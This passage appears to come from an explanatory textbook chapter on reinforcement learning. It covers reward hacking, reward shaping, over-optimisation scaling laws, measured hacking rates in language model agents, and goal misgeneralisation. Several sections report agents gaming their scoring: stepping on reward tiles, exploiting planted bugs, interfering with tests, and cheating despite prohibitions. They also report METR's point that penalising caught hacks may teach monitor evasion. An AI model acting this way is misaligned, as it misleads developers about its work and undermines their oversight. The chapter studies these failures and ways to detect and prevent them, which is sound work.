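One wrong steering label in NVIDIA's data would have had little effect, because thousands of correct frames outweigh it. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, and supervised networks do learn shortcuts from them, but the data set stays the same whatever the network does. A reinforcement learner produces its own data, so if the reward for some rare behaviour is too high, each update makes that behaviour more likely and the next batch contains more of it. The designer can't check all the rewards in advance like a list of labels, because the reward applies to anything the agent might do, including behaviour nobody has thought of.

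*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is weighted 60% on quality and 40% on a spurious feature. If only the third answer has this feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

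Before training, this reward looks good, with a correlation of 0.82 with quality, because the third answer hardly ever appears. If we then train the model with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results, as in the derivation of DPO.

| Training | Chance of the worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
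| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild (β = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training helps, mostly by moving probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, but strong training moves it to the worst answer. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving. A supervised model that made the same scoring error would be badly wrong on 2% of answers, and that share would not grow.

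### A race that pays for not finishing

A reward can also go wrong when every part of it seems sensible. Imagine a racing game that gives 10 points for finishing and, to encourage progress, 1 point for touching a marker that reappears after a few steps. The discount factor is 0.99. An agent that finishes after 20 steps earns a return of

10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.2

An agent that circles the marker and collects 1 point every 5 steps forever earns

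0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + … = 0.951 / (1 − 0.951) = 19.4

The best policy under this reward never finishes the race, so a better algorithm would only learn to circle more reliably. The designer could raise the finishing prize above 23.7 points or end each race early. A limit of 50 steps works because circling is then worth 7.7, less than finishing, but with a limit of 55 steps circling is worth 8.24 and finishing only 8.18.

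In 2016, an agent playing a racing game drove its boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a simple text version of a boat race. The environment showed the agent a reward and separately recorded a hidden score for what the designers wanted. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single reward tile and got a hidden score of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.4.

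This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because the model that completed laps also earned more visible reward, 24.1 against 9.4. Stepping on and off the tile was therefore a poor strategy by either measure. The gap was clearer in a task about watering tomatoes, where GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.3 but scored only 3.4 on the hidden measure. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but so did the gap between it and the hidden score. The models were competent enough at the start to find a locally rewarding strategy, and they settled on it before discovering the intended one.

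### Guiding the agent without changing the goal

Extra rewards for progress, known as reward shaping, make exploration easier, but as the race shows, they can also change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a cyclist on a row of four places. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. The cyclist now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, without limit. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist received rewards for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

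Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), any function that gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

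The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In an episode of any length, only the first and last potentials remain. The last one also disappears if the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, or if the task never ends and discounting shrinks the term towards zero. The agent's return then changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This change is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

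For the cyclist, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 points for each step forward and take away 3 for each step back. A round trip then loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. A designer who wants to use another form therefore has to know what about the environment makes it safe.

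The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Designers don't know this function in advance, so they use rough estimates, such as minus the number of steps to the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that for Q-learning with a table, this kind of shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates. Shaping therefore influences where the agent looks first, and a bad potential can make learning much slower even though the best policy remains the same.

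Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward even if the designer wanted a different one. In the race, it would shift 19.4 and 8.2 by the same amount, so the agent would still do best by circling.

### Where rewards come from

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed score | Cheap and repeatable | Leaves out whatever the designer forgot |
| Automatic test | Checks the result itself | Covers only some cases, and the agent may be able to interfere with it |
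| Human preference | Works for qualities nobody can define | Slow and expensive, and people can be fooled |
| Learned reward model | Applies human-like judgement to millions of responses | Unreliable on responses unlike its training data |

Rewards based on human judgement can still be proxies for the intended goal. In one case, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded this because they could not tell it from a grasp at that angle.

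A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number. It learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the developer can measure the model's accuracy on pairs held back from training. But that accuracy applies to responses like those in the pairs. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that it writes different responses, favouring those the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason why training on human feedback is more than supervised fine-tuning with a different loss.

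### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that cannot mislead. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy under the true reward, and P(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

P(π) < P(π′)  and  J(π) > J(π′)

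In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

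The first of these proxies also fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, never cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom one time in ten has a proxy return and a true return of 1.1, so the proxy ranks it above the first robot even though its true return is lower.

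Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the policies under consideration include all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change to these frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because such small changes remain possible.

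The theorem shows that no useful simplification of the true reward is safe under unlimited search over all policies. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will go wrong, because the definition of hackability treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster, and the two policies being compared may be ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for such reasons. They conclude that developers should limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and check the result before using it.

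*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the example with three answers, mild training raises quality from 0.74 to 0.82, so hacking under the 2024 definition occurs only after strong training, when quality falls to 0.47.

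### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its responses.

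The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. With this method, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

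Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold score. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. It falls only if the errors are linked to the kind of response that optimisation selects, as in the example with three answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the related example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so optimising the proxy does no harm. The paper also notes that the true reward does not always rise and then fall. With some proxies it improves throughout, and with others it declines from the start.

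Several of the 2022 findings bear on practice:

- Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.
- Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, while four times as many comparisons did.
- A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
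- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though this result may depend on the training settings.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the relation between the peak and the amount of preference data was not clear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for it. In their model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

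σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. Choosing the best of n draws from a normal distribution gains only about σ√(2 log n), so extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. The term K limits the gain in the same way, because moving a policy by K is roughly like choosing the best of eᴷ responses.

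Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. By the √log M rule, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The tests again used the gold model in place of human judgments, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

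*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning runs where the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging each response. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, even though the proxy score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

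### The goblin case

Reward errors can go unnoticed in a commercial product for months. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The habit was harmless and at first looked like a quirk, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creatures. The reward was supposed to measure playful language, but creature metaphors were an easy way to score well on it.

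The habit also spread beyond the setting OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Model-written responses containing the words had also entered the data for supervised fine-tuning, so later models learned the habit from examples as well as from rewards. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop it from mentioning goblins.

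OpenAI did not report a comparison of the same model trained with and without the faulty reward, so the evidence for the cause is circumstantial, though several findings support the same explanation. The contrast between labels and rewards is also less sharp in this case, because a reward error becomes a label error too once a developer uses the model's own responses as training examples.

### Measured rates of reward hacking

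Tool use gives language model agents more ways to earn a score without doing the work. They may find an answer left near the task, skip required steps, or interfere with the scoring. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as processing data or speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution, and a program checked the logs for signs of exploits.

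The main comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training centred on supervised fine-tuning, exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, did so in 13.9%.

The samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, which correspond to roughly 2 and 38 exploits in about 275 observations each. The intervals do not overlap, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown into four types of task deserves less weight. With about 60 separately scored steps per type, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper reports V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8%.

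Besides the difference in reinforcement learning, R1-Zero never had the supervised examples of normal behaviour that V3 received, which could account for part of the gap. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Gaps within other companies' model ranges are in the same direction, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for the reasoning model o3, but those models differ in even more ways.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models, each before and after reasoning training with reinforcement learning, in eight settings, most of which did not involve coding. The rate of exploits rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The smallest increase was in an Olmo model that had already trained on other reasoning models' outputs. On average, exploits increased by 301% in the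 coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of code and mathematics in the reinforcement learning.

Four pairs are better evidence than one, and they show how much the size of the effect depends on the test. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was 56%, whereas Thaman's figures for V3 and R1-Zero differ by a factor of 23. Some of the increases may also reflect greater ability, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to exploit it.

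### Whether more capable models hack more

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists studies that disagree on whether more capable models hack their rewards more. The coding company Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models. The same pattern held, except among Claude models, on ImpossibleBench, which gives models coding tests that no honest solution can pass. On SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, more capable models hacked less. However, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that the evaluation organisation METR had tested on its suite of software tasks.

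In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games so that a program could tell for certain when a model used one. Twelve models used a shortcut, or hacked, in 17.2% of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of honest wins (58.3%) and Gemma 4 31B the lowest (39.6%), but they hacked at similar rates, 9.5% and 9.0%. Across all twelve models, the correlation between honest wins and hacking is about 0.3, or below 0.1 without Gemma. A model's hacking rate in one setting also did not reliably predict its rate in another. GPT-5.4, for example, never read a hidden file containing the solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs.

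One reason for the disagreement may be that a more capable model is better at finding shortcuts but needs them less often. Both benchmarks found more hacking on harder tasks. In Thaman's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks but rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A study that keeps the tasks fixed while models improve may therefore find less hacking, and one that also makes the tasks harder may find more. Developers also train against hacking to different degrees, which affects any comparison between companies.

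### Checking what the reward pays for

The easiest check is a held-out test, a measure of the real goal that never enters the reward. This could be the share of episodes in which the agent finishes the race, new tests that a coding agent cannot see, or fresh human judgements for a reward model. The developer should run the test throughout training, since in the medical example the best model appeared at step 240 and the final score alone would not have shown this. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the developer can go back to an earlier version of the model and look for the cause. A test that the developer uses repeatedly to choose between versions gradually becomes another proxy, so some tests should stay unused until the end.

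A held-out test can miss hacks that also work on the test, and it doesn't show how the agent earned its score. The next check is therefore to read the attempts with the highest rewards, where successful hacks end up. In METR's June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the evaluators inspected runs with unusually high scores by hand. When they found a hack, they read every other run on that type of task and found many more attempts. The search for high scores had missed these because most hacking attempts had failed and left the score unremarkable.

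Searching for high scores works less well when scores have a ceiling, since an honest success and a hack then look the same. For such tasks, METR had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR compared the two methods on one set of runs, both found the same two hacks, the language model found two more, and the search for high scores found one that the model had missed. Both methods may have missed others. Reading the tested model's written reasoning also helps, but in Thaman's tests only 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale.

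METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking may teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses, and recommends repairing the scoring instead. Forbidding hacks in the instructions is also not enough. On one task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. In Roth and colleagues' text games, explicit prohibitions reduced hacking in all five models tested but did not end it.

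Changing the environment has worked better. Thaman restricted which files the agent could read, protected the scoring code, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Of the single measures, protecting the scoring code reduced exploits the most, by 41.5%, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. The models had already finished training, so the experiment shows that fewer opportunities mean fewer exploits, but not what a model would learn if it trained in the protected environment.

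After repairing an environment, the developer needs to repeat the same checks, because a model in training may find a different weakness. Thaman expects hardening to help less as models discover subtler exploits. The developer also has to remove the old hack from any model-written examples kept for later training, or the next model may learn it from them, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins.

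## Testing what the trained system does in new situations

Even when the reward is right and the agent cannot cheat, it may do something unwanted in a situation that training never included. Developers need to test three separate things:

- whether the skill carries over to new cases of the same kind, such as new levels of the same game
- whether the skill survives a change of conditions, such as a different camera or a different hospital
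- whether the agent still pursues the intended goal after such a change

A trained system can score poorly after a change of conditions because its skill fails or because it pursues the wrong goal, and the low score does not show which. For example, a delivery robot might get stuck in snow, which is a failure of skill, or it might cross the snow expertly and deliver to the wrong house because it has the wrong goal.

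### Scoring agents on their own training levels

Researchers in supervised learning routinely hold back part of their data for testing, because a network can memorise the examples it trains on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the most common benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning still encouraged researchers to train and test agents in the same environments. An agent playing an Atari game keeps meeting nearly identical situations, so researchers cannot tell from a high score alone whether it has learned a general skill or memorised a sequence of moves.

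Supervised learning has standard ways to reduce memorisation, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Researchers seldom used these methods in reinforcement learning, presumably because they bring no visible benefit when a system is tested on its training data.

To measure memorisation, Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin on the far right. The coin is the only reward. A computer generates each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels, and researchers can keep some for testing. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved, averaged over five runs.

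| Levels available in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels would rank first if tested on its training levels, but it fails a third of the levels it has not seen. With 500 training levels, dropout and the other techniques from supervised learning all narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Adding randomness helped more, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by increasing a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

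*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents overfitted small sets of levels in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In one experiment the levels always came in the same order, roughly as in the Atari set-up, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers randomised the order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

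Training on more levels can also raise an agent's score on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, Cobbe and colleagues found that this score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The CoinRun score probably rose because levels vary in difficulty, so a large set works as a curriculum, and because skills learned on some levels help with others.

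### Comparing the score with chance

A score on new levels means little unless we know what an agent could get by pressing buttons at random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this for eight Procgen games and compared it with agents that PPO had trained on 200 levels. In Heist, a maze game that pays 10 for success and 0 for failure, the average scores were:

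| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |

After the longer training, the agent scored roughly twice as high as random play on the training levels but showed no measurable gain on new ones, where it solved about 30% and random play solved about 32%. Judged by the training score alone, the agent would have seemed to improve steadily.

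The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so they differ in more than length. The training budgets were small, and the agents were weaker than standard Procgen agents in several games. But the score on new Heist levels also ended near 2 in the original Procgen results, so the failure is not specific to these agents.

In a game called Miner, Keshari found that trained agents' scores on new levels depended heavily on how the tester chose their actions. A tester can either sample each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. With sampling, the agents averaged 5.93, about five times the random-play score of 1.17. When the same networks always took the most probable action, they averaged 0.60 and scored below random play in all six runs. Of eleven published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, nine leave this choice to a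 default setting.

An ordinary classifier gets the most answers right by always giving the most probable label. But a game lasts many steps, and an agent that always takes its top action may keep repeating the same failing moves, whereas random play would eventually escape the loop. Keshari did not isolate this as the cause, but there is a more general argument for expecting such failures.

### Why new cases are harder for an agent than for a classifier

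Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that new cases create a problem in reinforcement learning that supervised learning does not have, even when they come from the same distribution as the training cases. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so training favours the map over the windows. But it will misread some new maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

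Ghosh and colleagues also turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess earns 0 points and ends the episode. A wrong guess loses 1 point, and the agent must guess again from the same picture. They trained a deep Q-network on this task, and it learned to give the same answer at every step. This policy is perfect on the training pictures because the first guess is always right. If the network's first guess on a new picture is wrong, however, it keeps repeating that guess and never reaches the correct label.

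A small calculation shows the cost. Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures and the discount factor is 0.99. If it repeats its wrong guesses forever, its average return is

0.1 × (−1 − 0.99 − 0.99² − …) = 0.1 × (−1 / 0.01) = −10

If its second guess is always right, the average return is

0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

The two agents classify pictures equally well on the first attempt, and both score 0 on the training set. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from what they do after a mistake. Even guessing randomly among the ten labels after the first mistake would bring the average to about −0.9.

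The best strategy is a process of elimination, in which the agent tries the most likely label, then the next most likely, and so on. This requires memory, because the picture looks the same at every step. An agent without memory should guess at random in certain proportions. If label i is right with probability pᵢ and the agent guesses it with probability qᵢ, it needs on average

Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

guesses, ignoring discounting. This sum is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. With one label at 90% and another at 10%, the agent should guess them 75% and 25% of the time, and it then makes 0.6 mistakes per picture on average.

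Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden fact is something the agent failed to learn. The picture fully determines the label, so the environment hides nothing. But many rules for labelling pictures are consistent with the training set, and the agent does not know which is true. In effect, each new episode takes place in an environment M drawn at random from those that remain possible. The expected return on new cases is

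E[J(π, M)], averaged over the environments M that fit the training data

where J(π, M) is the return of policy π in environment M. An ordinary algorithm maximises the return in a single environment, the one made up of the training cases, and Ghosh and colleagues show that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. The best policy may even take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Looking through the windows is an example, since in each particular zoo it would be better to go straight to the otters.

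This may explain why randomness helped in CoinRun. But a fixed amount of randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be. The agent should follow the route it knows in a familiar maze but may need to explore an unfamiliar one.

Ghosh and colleagues built a method on this idea, called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and equalled it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained network's, and LEEP avoided this decline. The researchers chose these four games because earlier work had found large gaps between scores on training levels and new levels. They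 describe their approximation as crude.

The argument applies mainly to agents with a limited set of training cases. An agent that saw a new picture in every episode would sometimes guess wrong during training and lose reward by repeating the wrong guess, so training would push it to learn what to do next.

### Keeping the skill but losing the goal

In every CoinRun level, old or new, the coin lay at the right-hand end. An agent that solved 98% of new levels might have learned to collect coins or to run to the right, and the tests could not distinguish between the two.

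Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as though it had a different goal. They produced it in four set-ups, all based on Procgen games.

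| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the end, often past the coin |
| The cheese is always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| The goal is a yellow line | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
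| Opening chests earns reward, and there are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last set-up, each chest uses up one key. During training keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so an agent that gathered keys and sometimes visited chests did well. In the test, half the keys were useless because there were too few chests to use them on. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward, and it sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

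The yellow line case is different because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The agent's choice is wrong only if the designer meant shape to matter.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralisation:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions, and in new conditions it simply fails.
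2. There must be some other goal, a proxy, that goes with the intended one in training but comes apart from it in the test.

Most real tasks meet both conditions, but the agent may still learn the intended goal instead of a proxy. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier for the network and algorithm to learn. A proxy has an advantage if it relies on simpler features, as "go right" does compared with recognising a coin, or if the agent can make progress on it more often, as with keys.

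### A little of the right variety

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. But the designer has to know which feature to vary. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, obstacles and difficulty, which made the agent more skilful but did not train it to pursue the coin.

The agent was harder to correct in the maze than in the coin game. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. One possible reason is that cheese near the corner is weaker evidence against "go to the corner" than a coin at the start of a level is against "run to the end".

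The researchers distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill by asking whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following an arbitrary rule with no goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world, one policy walked to the goal's old position, and the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was above 99.9%. The probability was only 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so in the games the researchers judged the agents' goals by watching them.

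Such judgements can be too coarse. The coin agent might have been running to the right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran through it every time. Yet the critic, or value network, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, so checking that a value network has learned the right thing would not show that the policy has.

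Goal misgeneralisation differs from the reward hacking in the boat race. The boat scored highly on a badly written reward function, whereas the coin agent had a correct reward function and scored poorly on it in the test. The developer can therefore use the original reward function to detect goal misgeneralisation, but only in an environment where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour.

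### The same fault in a supervised network

Networks trained on labels also learn proxies, usually called shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

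The network's AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on scans from a third, in Indiana. Doctors had found pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so the hospital alone was a strong clue. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. If we pick one scan with pneumonia and one without at random, ranking them only by hospital gets the order right 73% of the time and leaves most of the rest tied. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

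A network could easily use this clue. When the researchers trained one to identify the hospital system, it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from each of the two systems. The pneumonia network's results also fit this explanation. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, which means much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

In a controlled version, the researchers chose training scans so that pneumonia was either equally common in both systems or ten times as common in one. The imbalance raised the AUC on new scans from those systems but not on scans from Indiana. The Indiana AUC is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because the set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The researchers also could not rule out other differences between hospitals.

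As in CoinRun, the cause is that two features occur together in the training data and the training signal does not show which one matters. The same ambiguity would arise without reward if a network were trained to imitate a player whose coins always lay on the right.

In reinforcement learning, an agent with the wrong goal may take hundreds of actions towards it, and a more skilful agent gets further, whereas the pneumonia network's mistake is one wrong score for one scan. Training also corrects the two faults differently. A scan that breaks the pattern has a label that gives the right answer, but an agent that runs past a misplaced coin only misses the reward. It has to touch the coin, perhaps by chance, before training can reinforce going there.

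### Whether a trained model seeks the reward itself

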